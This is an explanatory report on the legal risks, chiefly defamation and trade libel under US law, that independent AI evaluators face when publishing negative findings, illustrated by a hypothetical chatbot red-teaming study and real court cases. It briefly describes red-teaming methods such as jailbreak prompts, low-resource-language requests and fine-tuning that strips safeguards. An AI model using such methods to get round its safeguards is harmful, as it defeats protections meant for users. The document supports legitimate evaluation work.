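# Legal risks for independent evaluators who publish negative findings about AI developers

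## Who tests AI models independently and how a legal claim against them proceeds

An independent evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or safety claims and reports the results. Much of this work is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce prohibited output. Outsiders have shown, for example, that a chatbot's safeguards can fail when a request is in a less widely used language, and that a paying customer can remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) collects many such findings and argues that developers benefit from them, since outsiders often spot a flaw before it does serious damage.

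Developers sometimes object to negative findings, which can lose a company customers and attract regulators. US law allows the company to bring several kinds of claim against whoever published the findings. Many of these claims are hard to win, but even a weak one can do harm because the evaluator starts paying for a defence when the first legal letter arrives.

### Evaluators and their routes to a model

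University researchers, nonprofits, journalists and commercial testing firms evaluate models, with varying degrees of independence. A firm that tests a model for a fee is separate from the developer but depends on it for income. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked each company to describe its financial and governance ties to every outside evaluator it used, and to say whether the evaluator depended on its business. A university or newspaper facing a legal threat usually has lawyers, while a small nonprofit often has none.

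Most outside testers start with an ordinary customer account. To open one, they must accept the terms of service, a contract that includes the developer's policy on permitted uses. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the leading companies' terms in early 2024 and found that they prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws. Some companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without a warning, a reason or a chance to appeal. An ordinary account also limits what a tester can learn. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model itself, from a separate filter on the user's input or from the interface, and a customer cannot easily tell which. A report that blames the wrong component contains an error that the developer could cite in a legal dispute.

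The second route is a signed agreement with the developer, either through a research access programme or as a paid contractor. It can give the evaluator access to a model before release, or to internals that customers never see, such as the scores a model assigns to each possible next word. In exchange, the evaluator usually has to keep information confidential, and sometimes has to let the developer review a report before publication. Admission was uneven in 2024. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get access, while those without connections might never hear back.

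Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot see the prompts or cut off access by suspending an account, although a licence may still restrict what users do. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models. Results from downloaded weights may also not apply to the developer's hosted product, which can have extra filters around the same model, so a careful evaluator will state which of the two it tested.

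### Claims about publication and claims about access

A developer's main legal claims against an evaluator concern either what the evaluator published or how the evaluator accessed the model.

| Claim | Objection | What the developer alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Publication | A false statement of fact, made to others with the required fault, harmed the company's reputation |
| Trade libel | Publication | A false statement about the quality of a product caused provable financial loss |
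| False advertising | Publication | False or misleading commercial promotion harmed the company's business |
| Interference | Publication | The evaluator wrongfully disrupted the company's contracts or expected business |
| Breach of terms of service | Access | The evaluator accepted the contract for using the model and then broke its rules |
| Breach of confidentiality | Access | The evaluator disclosed something it had a duty to keep secret |
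| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Access | The evaluator used a computer without authorisation |
| Section 1201 of US copyright law | Access | The evaluator bypassed a technical measure controlling access to a copyrighted work |

Accuracy is a strong defense against the publication claims but a weak one against the access claims, since a researcher can measure a failure rate perfectly and still have broken a contract to do it. The main protections also deal mostly with one kind of claim or the other. Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbors for access, in which developers promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers. For publication, anti-SLAPP statutes let courts dismiss weak suits over public speech early.

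### A failing grade, invented and real

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit with three staff opens an ordinary chatbot account and sends 200 requests that the chatbot's safeguards should block. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 78 of them, or 39%. Its developer advertises that it blocks 95% of such requests, which would have meant about 10 harmful answers. The nonprofit publishes its figures with a failing grade and writes that the company "misled the public".

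With 200 prompts, the margin of error around 39% is about seven percentage points either way, so chance in the selection of prompts cannot explain a gap that wide. The developer would have a stronger case if it challenged the choice of prompts. It could argue that its 95% figure came from plainly worded requests, while the nonprofit used jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past safeguards. It could also question who decided that an answer was harmful, and by what standard. The phrase "misled the public" is open to a separate challenge because the 200 prompts are evidence about the chatbot, not about the company's conduct.

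Some organisations publish critical verdicts on large AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They graded against absolute standards and had no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept each reviewer's grades confidential.

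Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also concluded that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios took the headline of its article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), from that conclusion rather than from any of the grades.

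The index's publisher faces a different mix of claims from the invented nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute worked largely from documents and other groups' benchmark results, which leaves a developer little to object to on access. The published wording gives a developer more to object to. An F is a judgement, but the index's remark that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI is much closer to a checkable fact. xAI had not returned the survey, and the institute acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice and that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. Printing those limits next to the grades helps readers see what "no evidence" is based on, and would help the institute if a company ever sued.

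### From demand letter to trial

A dispute usually begins with a demand letter, in which the company's lawyers object to the publication and ask for a correction, a retraction or an apology. In July 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sent one to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had studied hate speech on the platform. According to Poynter, the letter accused the group of making "troubling and baseless claims" and threatened to sue. X did sue, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

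The recipient's costs begin with the demand letter. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, asked lawyers what it takes to defend a website against suits over its users' posts. They estimated that answering a demand letter costs $3,000 or more, according to Engine's undated primer *Section 230*. Once a suit looks likely, the recipient must also preserve anything that could be relevant. For the hypothetical nonprofit, that would include the prompts, the chatbot's answers, every draft of the report and any staff messages about the grade.

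If the letter does not settle the dispute, the developer files a complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that the complaint must describe the harm, explain how the defendant caused it and ask the court for a remedy. The remedy may be money or an order to stop the harmful conduct. Federal courts hear claims under federal statutes such as the CFAA. They also hear disputes between residents of different states over more than $75,000, which can include defamation claims. The defendant then generally has 21 days to respond, according to U.S. Courts' guide for journalists.

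The first chance to end the case is a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the developer's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Even a nonprofit with good data therefore generally cannot win at this stage by proving that the 78 answers were harmful. It has to find a legal flaw in the complaint. Engine's lawyers estimate that the motion costs $15,000 to $40,000, and occasionally as much as $80,000. They also warn that a plaintiff who loses almost always gets to amend the complaint and try again. An evaluator would probably pay more than a website, because Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users write, does not protect an evaluator's own report.

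Defending against a determined plaintiff can cost far more than Engine's range, even if the case never gets near trial. Donald Trump sued Rupert Murdoch, *The Wall Street Journal* and its parent company for $10 billion over an article about a letter to Jeffrey Epstein. A judge dismissed the case in April 2026, and dismissed it again in October after Trump amended the complaint. *Rupert Murdoch sends Trump $1M legal bill after lawsuit defeat* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the defendants then requested $1,011,996 in lawyers' fees for about 1,130 hours of work over 15 months. That is roughly $895 an hour. A court may reduce or refuse the request, and Trump has appealed the dismissal.

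A case that survives the motion moves into discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Engine's lawyers estimated that defending a suit through this stage costs $100,000 to more than $500,000, though most offered only general guesses. The developer could ask our invented nonprofit for its grading notes and emails with donors, and could question all three staff members. A company suing over the Future of Life Institute's index would surely want the reviewers' confidential marks. The nonprofit could in turn demand the internal tests behind the 95% claim, which gives a developer a reason not to sue if those files contain something embarrassing.

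That check does not always work. The charity Planet Aid sued the nonprofit newsroom Reveal in August 2016 over stories that tied the charity to an alleged cult and questioned its spending. The complaint listed 80 objections, and Planet Aid put its damages at about $25 million, twice the annual budget of Reveal's parent organisation. Discovery took nearly two years. Reveal disclosed hundreds of thousands of documents and 500 audio recordings, and its lawyers went through the reporters' notes to remove anything that could identify a confidential source. At one point two reporters and an editor were working on the case full time. The court did not give Reveal the same access to Planet Aid's records. Columbia Journalism Review's *What a costly lawsuit against investigative reporting looks like*, written from Reveal's side, says that legal fees for discovery alone ran into the millions and that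 free legal help saved the newsroom from financial ruin.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no factual dispute needs one and the law clearly favours that side. An evaluator's records can help at this stage because the judge now looks at evidence. If the judge refuses, the case can go to a jury of six to twelve people, who normally have to be unanimous. The developer must show that its version is more likely true than not, though some questions in a defamation case require stronger proof. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, when the appeals court upheld Reveal's victory in August 2022, it held that no reasonable fact-finder could see "clear and convincing evidence" that Reveal had published with actual malice. Actual malice means that the publisher knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded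 whether they were.

In the United States, each side generally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. California's anti-SLAPP law is one such statute, and it applied in Reveal's case. Six years after filing its suit, Planet Aid agreed to pay $1.925 million towards Reveal's legal fees. According to Daily Journal's *News nonprofit gets $2M settlement for fees in anti-SLAPP case* (2022), this was the largest settlement of a fee dispute under that law.

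*Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (Keating, Knowles-Gardner and Greenberg, 2025) estimates a median cost of $39,000 to defeat a typical meritless defamation suit in court, but notes that some defences cost millions. The median is probably too low for an evaluator of AI models to plan around, because the cost depends heavily on how long the plaintiff is willing to continue, and the leading AI developers can afford to litigate for years. Media Matters, a watchdog group that Elon Musk's X sued over its research, spent more than $15 million on legal fees in 20 months, according to The Advocate, though that total also covers government investigations.

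The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, many of them in settlements whose terms stay private. Engine's lawyers observed that a startup facing trial will almost always try to settle, even when it would probably win. Keating and colleagues note that a settlement can require someone who has published criticism to apologise and promise to stop criticising. The three-person nonprofit could therefore take its report down even if it had counted the 78 harmful answers correctly.

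## Defamation claims over published findings

A developer unhappy with a published result will probably consider a defamation claim first. Prominent companies rarely win such claims easily in US courts, and since 2022 judges have rejected claims by the maker of an automated gunshot detector and the maker of an artificial sweetener. An evaluator can still lose, most easily by accusing a company of something the tests could not have shown.

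### What the developer has to prove

State law defines defamation, so the elements vary slightly by state. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) lists the usual ones as falsity, defamatory meaning, publication, fault and damages. The plaintiff must also show that the statement was about them. In the example of the hypothetical nonprofit, which counted 78 harmful answers to 200 requests and gave the chatbot a failing grade, the developer would have to prove the following.

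| Element | What the developer must show | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| About the plaintiff | Readers would connect the statement with the company | Easy, since the nonprofit named the company |
| Publication | Someone other than the company received the statement | Easy, since the nonprofit posted it online |
| Defamatory meaning | The statement would lower the company's reputation | Easy for "misled the public", harder for a bare count |
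| Falsity | The substance of the statement is untrue | Disputed |
| Fault | Actual malice if the company is a public figure, and usually negligence if it is not | Depends on what the staff knew and did |
| Damage | The company suffered harm, unless the law presumes it | Lost customers or investors |

In defamation law, publication includes an email to one regulator or donor as well as a post on a website. Sending a draft only to the developer is not publication, so asking the company for comment carries little risk in itself. Criticism of a product is not always criticism of its maker, so a developer that disputes only the reported count may have to sue for trade libel rather than defamation.

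The burden of proving falsity matters a lot when nobody can repeat a test. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the US Supreme Court put that burden on the plaintiff, at least when a media organisation has spoken on a matter of public concern. (English law makes the defendant prove truth.) If the developer has replaced the model and no one can rerun the test, the doubt should generally count against the developer. It probably makes little difference that a nonprofit evaluator is not a media organisation. *Bloggers = Media for First Amendment Libel Law Purposes* (Volokh, 2014) reports that a federal appeals court held in *Obsidian Finance Group v. Cox* that everyone who speaks to the public gets the same First Amendment protection, whether or not they belong to the press. Volokh represented the defendant, a blogger, in that case.

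A statement also does not have to be exactly right. Under the rule of substantial truth, a judge compares the effect of the published words on an average reader, which lawyers call the "gist" or "sting", with the effect the precise truth would have had. Suppose a recount of the nonprofit's results finds 74 harmful answers rather than 78. The failure rate drops from 39% to 37%, and a reader would think no better of a chatbot whose maker advertises a 5% failure rate. If the recount finds only 12, the sting of the published figure was false, because the actual rate is 6%, close to what the maker advertises.

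An otherwise sound defamation claim can fail if the plaintiff can't show harm. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, one of the judge's reasons was that Walters admitted the statement had done no harm. Only the journalist had seen it, and the journalist had established within 90 minutes that it was false. A developer suing over a widely read report would have more evidence of harm.

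### When a developer counts as a public figure

The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Alabama had won $500,000 over a civil rights advertisement that contained small errors, such as the number of times the police had arrested Martin Luther King. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that a public official must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures.

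*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) defined who counts as a public figure. A magazine had falsely called the lawyer Elmer Gertz a communist, and the Court held that he was a private figure despite his work on a prominent case. People can be public figures for all purposes because of their fame or power, or only for a particular controversy that they joined in order to influence it. The Court reasoned that both groups can usually get their reply heard and have accepted the risk of scrutiny. States may let private plaintiffs win on less than actual malice, but may not impose liability without any fault. In practice, private plaintiffs must usually prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

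The Supreme Court has never set a separate test for when a company is a public figure, and lower courts consider factors such as the company's prominence and its part in the dispute. The leading AI developers would very likely qualify as public figures in a dispute over the safety of their models. They advertise that safety, publish reports about it and lobby governments on it, and they can easily get a reply into the news. ShotSpotter, the gunshot-detection company, did not contest that it was a public figure when it sued. The actual malice standard can apply to less famous businesses too. In June 2026 a federal appeals court applied it to Jewel, a business that had sued over an advertisement, and Jewel lost because it could not show actual malice, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2026).

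A small startup that sells one model to hospitals and never appears in the press might well be a private figure, and the evaluator's own report cannot change that. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued a senator who had mocked his federally funded research on monkeys. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot make someone a public figure through the attack that led to the lawsuit. An evaluator of small developers should therefore expect a court to ask whether the testing was careful as well as honest.

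Some judges have criticized the actual malice rule. When Alan Dershowitz lost a suit against CNN in August 2025, one appeals judge wrote that only *Sullivan* stood "between Dershowitz and justice", according to the law firm Benesch. Dershowitz asked the Supreme Court to take the case that December. Lower courts were still applying the standard in the summer of 2026, and it remains the main reason a large developer would struggle to win a defamation claim.

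### Fact, opinion and disclosed evidence

Only a statement of fact can be defamatory, but adding "in our opinion" does not turn a fact into an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a sports columnist had written that everyone at a wrestling match knew the coach had later lied under oath about it. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but the Supreme Court refused to create a general exemption for opinion. It held that the column implied that the coach had committed perjury, which a court could check. Since then, courts have asked whether a reasonable reader would take the words to state or imply a fact that someone could prove false.

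An evaluator who publishes the evidence is in a better legal position than one who publishes only a verdict. If a nonprofit writes only "this chatbot is dangerous," readers may assume that it knows something damaging that it hasn't disclosed. If it adds a table of 200 prompts and answers, readers can see the basis for the verdict and disagree with it. The ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) describes the rule as protecting opinions as long as speakers share the facts behind them. Those facts must be right, though, and an omission that changes their meaning can remove the protection.

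*Using Links as Citations Helps Gizmodo Defeat a Defamation Claim* (2012), a legal blog post about a suit against a technology site, argues that an article full of links to its sources should be especially hard to attack as defamatory, even if the writing is rude, because readers can open the sources and judge for themselves.

Courts have given scientific conclusions even more protection. *Court rules scientific articles are protected*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, covers an appeals ruling that protected a scientific article's conclusions as long as the article accurately described its data and method. Even if the conclusions were misleading and cost a company money, the court left it to other scientists to dispute them. A judge also dismissed a suit by the drug company Cassava Sciences against people who had questioned its data, finding that most of their statements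 were opinion or scientific debate and that the rest lacked actual malice. In a passage quoted by Reason, the judge suggested alternatives to suing, such as letting a neutral laboratory try to replicate Cassava's results. A report on a nonprofit's own website might get less deference than a journal article, but a detailed method section would strengthen the case for treating them alike.

### ShotSpotter v. VICE Media

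ShotSpotter sells police departments a network of microphones for detecting gunfire. Software filters out noises such as fireworks, and human reviewers listen to the remaining clips to decide whether to send an alert. In July 2021 VICE published an article headlined "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI". It drew on court files from three criminal cases. An editor went further in tweets promoting the article, claiming that police regularly asked the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air" and adding "Blatant corruption".

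ShotSpotter sued in October 2021 over 15 statements in the article, the tweets and a podcast, and asked for just over $300 million. Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court dismissed the whole case less than nine months later, before discovery (*ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC*, 2022).

ShotSpotter's defamation claim over VICE's statement that the company altered alerts failed because one of ShotSpotter's own engineers had confirmed the practice under oath. A lawyer asked whether staff regularly changed a sound's classification on a customer's instructions, and the engineer replied, "It happens all the time." Judge Rennie applied California's privilege for fair and true reports of court proceedings. An AI evaluator could use the privilege when quoting testimony from a lawsuit against a developer, but it would not cover reports of the evaluator's own tests.

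The rest of the ruling applies better to evaluators. Rennie treated the tweets as opinion because each one linked to the article or to an excerpt from the evidence, which readers could check before accepting the editor's interpretation. He found other passages substantially true even though they lacked context. For instance, VICE had reported that the audio of a disputed fifth gunshot had disappeared. The audio had disappeared, but only after a jury heard it, and the company's policy was to delete such recordings.

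The links also helped VICE on the motion to dismiss, when a judge normally looks only at the complaint. Rennie read the linked documents because they were effectively part of the article ShotSpotter was suing over. He used them to see what they contained, not to decide whether every fact in them was correct. If the invented nonprofit linked its report to a full log of prompts and answers, a judge might similarly be able to see at this stage what the nonprofit had disclosed.

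### Gino v. Harvard

Data Colada is a blog on which three professors, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, check published research in behavioural science. In 2021 they gave Harvard Business School evidence of suspect data in papers by Francesca Gino, a well-known professor there. Harvard ran its own investigation, concluded that Gino had committed misconduct and placed her on unpaid leave. In June 2023 Data Colada published four posts alleging that at least four of her papers "contain fake data", as The Harvard Crimson's *Embattled by Data Fraud Allegations* (2023) reported. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued Harvard and the bloggers for $25 million.

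The Data Colada case closely parallels an evaluation dispute because the defendants had analysed someone else's data and inferred that something was wrong. In Data Colada's own account of its defence, the data and the analysis were the facts, and the inference that "someone altered the data" was the opinion. That inference leaves open who altered the data.

Judge Myong Joun dismissed every claim against the bloggers in September 2024. *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (Byrne, 2024) reports that Joun treated Gino as a public figure because of her standing in academic and business circles, so she had to show actual malice. The ruling described what the bloggers sent to Harvard as their "subjective interpretation of the facts available to them" (quoted in Slashdot, *Court Clears Researchers of Defamation for Identifying Manipulated Data*). Joun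 also rejected the theory that the bloggers had conspired with Harvard, because Gino had alleged no facts suggesting an agreement.

Joun also dismissed the defamation claim over Harvard's notices asking journals to retract the papers. Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor's Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024) reported that the notices did not directly accuse Gino of fraud and that they set out Harvard's basis at length. However, Joun let her sue Harvard for breach of contract over the unpaid leave.

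The bloggers won before discovery but still faced heavy costs. Supporters had given more than $378,000 to their defence fund. The bloggers later asked Joun to make Gino pay their legal bills, but he refused in July 2025, two months after Harvard revoked her tenure. *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (Byrne, 2025) reports that he had found her defamation claims weak but was not persuaded that she had sued in bad faith.

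### Recent rulings on ratings and technical findings

The news site Consortium News sued NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the suit. In the passage quoted by Reason, she found that the challenged statements were opinions, and that Consortium News had not plausibly alleged that they were false or adequately alleged actual malice. The site's editor, Lauria (2025), writes in *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG* that the site then paid NewsGuard $65,000 in legal fees. Like NewsGuard's ratings, a published grade for an AI model applies a rater's standards to material that others can inspect.

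A May 2026 ruling concerned a statement closer to a technical audit finding. A cybersecurity company said publicly in 2015 that a cancer-screening firm's file of patient information was exposed on a file-sharing network, and the firm sued for defamation. *Defamation Claims Over Leaked Patient Data File Dismissed On Summary Judgment* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania ruled for the security company and its former chief executive on the last remaining claim. The ruling came some eleven years after the statements, and few small evaluators could keep paying lawyers for that long.

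The sweetener case is the most relevant to anyone who tests products. Susan Schiffman, a scientist at North Carolina State University, published a paper in 2023 reporting that a chemical related to sucralose can damage DNA. The university's press release mentioned Splenda, a sucralose sweetener, and Schiffman told a television station that people should avoid sucralose. TC Heartland, which makes Splenda, sued her over these public comments. She countersued over a webpage that attacked her research.

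Heartland had real objections. Schiffman had tested sucralose from a laboratory supplier, not Splenda, and Heartland said its own tests found none of the chemical in its product. A university panel found that she had departed from best practice by leaving out negative data, though it did not find intent to mislead or misconduct. Eagles (2026), in *TC Heartland LLC v. Susan S. Schiffman*, nevertheless ruled against both sides. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge dismisses Splenda lawsuit, says courts wrong place for research debate*, the judge found that Schiffman had accurately summarised her paper in the media and told the parties to go back to their laboratories. Heartland plans to appeal.

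An AI evaluator who tests a developer's downloadable weights and then criticises its hosted chatbot is doing something similar to what Schiffman did. Her victory is encouraging, but it took three years and depended on a peer-reviewed paper, and an appeals court may disagree. Naming the tested system in the report is safer than relying on her case.

Publishers do not win every motion. In *Toptal, LLC v. Bloomberg L.P.* (2025), a Delaware Superior Court judge dismissed part of a company's suit against Bloomberg and let the rest continue.

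### Omitted results, known errors and refusals to correct

Actual malice means that the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or seriously doubted it when they published. It has nothing to do with spite, so an evaluator may dislike a company and hope that it fails the test. A public figure has to prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, the stronger standard that Planet Aid failed to meet against Reveal. According to *The Satanic Temple v. Newsweek*, a summary by the law firm CDAS, a federal appeals court held in that case that a publisher with no doubts has no duty to investigate further. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a product disparagement case, the Supreme Court held that a loudspeaker reviewer's inexact wording did not prove actual malice.

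ShotSpotter made most of the arguments an AI developer would make. It said VICE had ignored contrary information, picked the facts that suited it, decided on the story in advance, wanted the traffic and refused to retract. Judge Rennie rejected all of these arguments. VICE had no duty to print flattering facts, and most news articles come from organisations with a financial motive and a dislike of retractions. Even a dozen errors would not amount to malice if they came from carelessness.

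The result changes if the publisher has seen proof that the statement is wrong. Rennie contrasted VICE with an author who said on television that a man had a conviction for drunk driving, after reading the man's arrest report, which listed public drunkenness and resisting arrest. He also discussed a suit that another Delaware judge had allowed to continue, in which the voting-machine company Dominion sued Fox News over claims of election fraud. Fox had received contrary evidence from the Justice Department and election experts, and some of its own reporters had openly rejected the fraud claims. Fox settled in 2023 for $787.5 million.

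For a tester, omitted results fall between those cases. Suppose the nonprofit also ran 200 plainly worded requests and got only nine harmful answers (4.5%). It can publish only the 39% figure for jailbreak prompts and remain literally accurate. But if it writes that the chatbot "fails 39% of the time" without mentioning jailbreaks, its own files contain test results that contradict the sentence. Schiffman's case suggests that leaving out negative data does not automatically prove malice. A jury might still judge an evaluator much more harshly for leaving out the result that supported the developer's advertisement.

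If a staff member discovers before publication that the grading software counted refusals as harmful answers, the nonprofit cannot safely publish the old total. A colleague's unexplained objection is less serious, but it would help a plaintiff who obtained it in discovery. In the Dominion case, the court treated dissent inside Fox as a sign that those who kept repeating the claims knew they were false or were reckless about whether they were true.

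A refusal to correct a claim is usually weak evidence of malice in the original publication, because courts judge malice at the time of publication. But if the developer sends logs showing that the nonprofit tested the wrong model, and the nonprofit then repeats its figures in a new edition or a press interview, the developer can argue that the nonprofit knew by then that they were wrong. A bare denial would support that argument much less, since companies deny most criticism.

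### Testing four sentences from the invented report

"The chatbot gave harmful answers to 78 of 200 requests" is mostly a statement of fact. The developer can count the answers, check that they came from its model and dispute what "harmful" means. The claim should be defensible if the log is accurate, and a small counting mistake would not matter. "Harmful" is partly a judgement, so the evaluator should publish the standard it used and how often two graders disagreed. It would also be considerably safer to write that the chatbot "gave answers that our graders classed as harmful".

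The failing grade is an opinion if readers can see how the nonprofit reached it. A developer can show that other graders would have been more lenient, but it cannot prove an F false the way it can prove a count false. The Delaware courts took a similar approach to a fact-checker's "Hoax Alert" label on posts by the commentator Candace Owens. They held that readers would understand the label as exaggerated language warning of inaccurate information, not as a charge that Owens was deliberately lying. The grade loses protection if the nonprofit misstates its own rules. If its rubric awards an F only above 30% and the true failure rate was 12%, the grade falsely implies a failure rate above 30%.

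Suppose the nonprofit also called the chatbot "unsafe for children". Parents would probably assume that the nonprofit had tested what happens when a child uses the product, even though "unsafe" sounds like a judgement. If the nonprofit used an adult account and wrote no prompts in a child's voice, the developer has a serious objection, and a stronger one if it runs extra safeguards on children's accounts. The nonprofit could instead write: "We tested an adult account. Given these results, we would not recommend the chatbot for children." This gives parents nearly the same advice without implying that the nonprofit tested a child's use of the product.

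"Misled the public" is the most dangerous of the four. It could mean that the company's advertisement gave people a wrong impression, which the test may support, or that the company knew its safeguards were worse than advertised and lied. The 200 answers cannot show that the company knew, and it may have believed its 95% figure. Like the accusation of perjury in *Milkovich*, a claim about what the company knew can be proved false with documents and testimony, and the company holds most of the relevant documents.

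A claim about knowledge or motive also makes actual malice easier to prove. The staff know they tested a chatbot and saw no internal emails. If one of them writes to a colleague "we can't show they knew, but it'll get attention", the developer has evidence of serious doubt in the evaluator's own words. Some judges, however, allow harsh language about motive. Spill's *Court Dismisses Matt Taibbi's Defamation Lawsuit Over Owned* reproduces a ruling on a book that described Taibbi as "owned" and "bought" by billionaires. The judge treated those words as rhetoric about facts that the book disclosed and Taibbi mostly did not dispute. The claim over the editor's "Blatant corruption" tweet about ShotSpotter failed for similar reasons. The nonprofit could try the same defence, but "misled" in a technical report reads more like a finding than rhetoric.

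The nonprofit also gains very little from taking the risk, because readers can draw the conclusion themselves from "The company advertises that it blocks 95% of such requests. In our test it blocked 61%." The phrase "such requests" must also accurately describe what the advertised figure covered. If that figure excluded jailbreak prompts, the nonprofit should say so in the next sentence.

### Drafting and keeping records

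Most of the protection comes from work done before publication. An evaluator should save every prompt and answer with the date, model version, account type and settings. It should also save a copy of any company claim it plans to dispute, since web pages change. It should write down the grading standard before seeing the results. Two people can then grade the answers separately and record how they settled disagreements. These records help show that the evaluator believed its figures. They also help show reasonable care if a court decides that the developer is a private figure.

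The published version should include the method, the limits and any results that weigh against the finding. If some prompts are too dangerous to publish in full, the evaluator can describe them by category, publish harmless examples and offer the complete set to qualified reviewers. Readers can then check less than they could with a full log, so the evaluator should word the verdict more carefully. A general warning that the report may contain errors is a poor substitute for these steps. OpenAI's warnings about ChatGPT's mistakes helped it defend against Walters's claim, but readers expect an evaluator to have checked its counts.

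Before publishing, the evaluator should send the developer the specific findings and allow enough time for a proper answer. VICE asked ShotSpotter for comment and printed the company's reply that courts had admitted its evidence in 190 cases. The judge later cited this in VICE's favour. Asking carries a risk, because if the developer responds with good evidence of an error, the evaluator can no longer claim not to have known. It should then check the point, fix the report if necessary and keep a note of what it did. The same applies to objections from its own staff. Deleting awkward messages once a lawsuit looks likely would be far worse than having to explain them.

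The press release and social media posts need the same review as the report. Heartland sued over Schiffman's public comments rather than her paper, and ShotSpotter listed each of the editor's three tweets as a separate defamatory statement. Every post should link to the full findings, and whoever gives interviews should know which claims the tests support.

If a complaint arrives after publication, someone who did not do the original grading should check it against the log. If the check finds a real error, the evaluator should promptly add a dated correction to the report and to any post that repeated the error. If the check confirms the figures, the evaluator can leave the report online and reply with the evidence, ideally after a lawyer has read the reply.

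## Trade libel, false advertising and interference claims

A developer can also sue over the harm a report did to its product rather than to its own reputation. The main claim of this kind is trade libel, also called product disparagement. Unlike defamation law, which protects a company's good name, trade libel protects its sales, so the developer has to prove that it lost sales.

### Connecting lost sales to a report

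A trade libel plaintiff must prove that the statement was false, that the publisher was at fault and that it caused special damages, meaning specific financial losses. Courts sometimes presume harm in defamation cases, but not in trade libel. Many states also follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, which in effect requires actual malice even when the plaintiff is not a public figure. A small private developer that could win a defamation case by proving carelessness might therefore lose a trade libel case over the same report.

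Federal procedure requires plaintiffs to state special damages specifically in the complaint. If the developer of the hypothetical chatbot says only that it "lost customers", a judge can dismiss the claim before discovery. Alleging that sales fell 8% in the quarter after the nonprofit's report would help little, because a price rise or a rival's new model could explain the drop.

The developer would have a much stronger claim if it named a hospital group that cancelled a $600,000 contract and produced an email from the group's purchasing manager citing the failing grade. It would still have to show that the false part of the report caused the cancellation. If a recount found 74 harmful answers instead of 78, the hospital would surely have cancelled anyway, but if it found only 12, the email would be very damaging to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's lawyers would then want to know whether the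 hospital had complained about the chatbot or asked other suppliers for prices before the report came out.

A plaintiff can most easily identify the customers it lost when only a few people received the statement. *FilmOn's chutzpah doesn't pay off* (Tushnet, 2017) describes a lawsuit by the video site FilmOn against DoubleVerify, a company that checks websites for online advertisers. DoubleVerify had labelled FilmOn's sites as copyright infringement and adult content in confidential reports, and clients who received the reports then cancelled their advertising agreements with FilmOn. An evaluator that sends private assessments to corporate buyers would similarly make it easier for a developer to identify lost customers.

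The developer of a chatbot with millions of monthly subscribers cannot know why each person left. Under the *Restatement*, if a statement has spread so widely that the plaintiff cannot identify the lost buyers, the plaintiff can instead prove a general fall in sales and rule out the other likely causes. Each side usually has to hire an economist for this, which a small nonprofit would struggle to afford.

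### Bose v. Consumers Union

In 1970 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the nonprofit Consumers Union, reviewed an unusual Bose loudspeaker that bounced most of its sound off the walls. The review said that individual instruments seemed to grow to gigantic size and tended to wander "about the room". Consumers Union refused to retract, and Bose sued for product disparagement, according to the syllabus of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984).

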